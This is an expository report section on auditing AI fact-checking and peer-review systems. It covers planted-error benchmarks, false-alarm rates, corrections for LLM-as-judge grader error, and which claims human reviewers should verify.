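*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used a good design to test twelve systems on 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, though one system reviewed only the astrophysics papers. Each paper came as a clean copy, to measure false alarms, and three altered copies, to measure how many errors a system finds. The altered copies contained 357 planted errors in total. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were false alarms, but a single average hides large differences between types of error. Among the leading systems, 30% of the flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags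 about general issues such as inconsistencies.

Even that test probably understates how common false alarms are, because the team counted only flags that the judges found clearly false, not ambiguous ones. To judge the flags about mathematics, the team used the mathematics module of Skepthical, the team's own entry in the comparison.

The test should use the same model, instructions and tools as the actual checks. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the planted errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Longer instructions raised Claude Code's score, running Opus 4.7, from 28.8% to 61.0%. A model's published score under one prompt is a poor guide to its performance under another, so a new model or prompt needs a new test.

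Testing on recent papers helps separate checking from memory, because an older paper's reviews or corrections may be in a model's training data. All 30 preprints appeared after the tested models' training cutoffs. FactReview's false-support rate was 6.2% on papers that first appeared after January 2026, close to its overall rate, which suggests that memory contributed little.

The faulty claims should include natural errors as well as planted ones. Natural errors can come from published corrections, or from concerns raised in public reviews if an expert first confirms them.

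Some claims in the test should have no decisive evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence from their test and left only passages written for other claims. Their systems still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. The team doesn't treat all of these as errors, since a model may know the answer from training. But a checker that reports what the evidence shows should have abstained. The results should list every verdict separately for sound, faulty and undecidable claims, so that abstentions stay visible in the percentages.

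Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker marks 7 of 100 faulty claims as supported, the 95% confidence interval for its false support rate runs from about 3% to 14%, and it is wider if many of the claims come from the same few papers.

### Auditing a model used as grader

Large tests often use a model to decide whether the checker was right, and this grader makes mistakes too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. If *p* is the share of answers that the grader passes, *a* is the share of correct answers it passes, and *r* is the share of wrong answers it rejects, then the estimated true share of correct answers is

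(*p* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers (*a* = 0.9) and rejects 70% of wrong ones (*r* = 0.7), a 60% pass rate implies that 50% of the checker's answers are correct. The same grader would pass 66% of the answers from a checker that is right 60% of the time, so a real difference of 10 points between the two checkers would look like 6.

People have to label a sample to estimate *a* and *r*. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a 10-point range takes about 200 labelled answers, no matter how many answers the grader judges. The sample doesn't need the same share of wrong answers as the full test, so an evaluator can collect more of the rarer kind. But the grader has to make mistakes at the same rates on the sample as on the full test.

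That condition can fail when the type of text changes. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini met the test for replacing an expert grader on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by models. A grader of agents' reports therefore needs to be audited on agents' reports. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that an evaluator comparing several models shouldn't assume the grader's error rates are the same for all of them, because a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

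An audit should record the direction of the errors as well as their number. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for brain-imaging analysis, reports a hand check of a random fifth of its graders' verdicts that confirmed 261 of 272. The other 11 were off by one level of severity, and the graders were mostly too strict. This is reassuring, although people who can already see a verdict when they check it may agree with it too readily.

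Errors can also follow a pattern that makes them easy to fix. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, a grader agreed with a person on 419 of 521 labels (80.4%). Much of the disagreement was about two fields in the citation record, the publication type and the DOI (a permanent identifier). For example, the grader penalized an agent for giving a preprint's DOI instead of the published version's. Without those two fields, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.67 to 0.84.

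The human labels are imperfect too. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators each labelled about 100 claims, mostly different ones. Gemini-3 Flash caught all 46 claims the second annotator considered unsupported, but the graders agreed less well with the first annotator, at 80% to 90%. With only one annotator, how reliable the graders looked would have depended on who did the labelling.

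Choosing a grader from a different model family than the system it grades also helps. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, models tend to score text higher when they recognize it as their own. A panel of different models reduces this bias but can't remove mistakes that all of them share. Where possible, it is better to grade with something the tested model can't influence, such as a calculation or a rerun.

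### What a person should verify

FactReview's rates also suggest that a reviewer's time is best spent on the claims it does not label Supported. Suppose 100 claims include 20 faulty ones and none that are undecidable. FactReview would label about 15 of the 20 Flawed or Questioned, 3 or 4 Unverified, and 1 or 2 Supported. It would also withhold the Supported label from about 18 of the 80 sound claims. A person who checked only the claims without that label would examine about 37 and could catch 18 or 19 of the 20 faulty ones.

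Whether to check the "supported" labels as well depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a check takes 10 minutes and always finds the fault, it saves time on average when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the work lost to it exceeds 10 minutes. That threshold is about eight hours of lost work at a 2% chance of a mistake and about two hours at 8%. A claim on which someone will base a clinical trial or a year of research therefore deserves a check whatever its label, while a minor claim in a literature summary usually doesn't. A random sample of the remaining "supported" labels is still worth reading, because it is the only way to notice a rise in the share that are wrong.

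What to look for depends on the status.

| Status | What a person should verify |
|---|---|
| Supported | The cited passage covers every part of the claim, including words such as "all" and "first"; no other table or appendix limits it |
| Flawed | The contradiction exists in the original PDF, and both results use the same data, metric and conditions |
| Questioned | The concern is real and would change the conclusion if it turned out to be right |
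| Unverified | Which checks found too little, where the system searched, and whether the missing evidence is obtainable |

A Flawed verdict needs the most care before anyone acts on it publicly, because a false accusation can damage an author's reputation, and the fault may lie in the PDF conversion or the reference. For a Questioned claim, the natural next step is to ask the authors. *EGTR-Review* (2026), a system that writes peer reviews, is instructed to ask for clarification and avoid strong factual judgments when it has found only a related paper's bibliographic details.

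The person checking also needs to see the material in which a mistake could occur. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its output. The agent never fully completed a task because the bugs were in code the reviewers couldn't see. Feedback at the level of the code fixed the problem. To check a claim about a rerun, a person therefore needs the command, the settings and the log, not just the agent's summary of the result.
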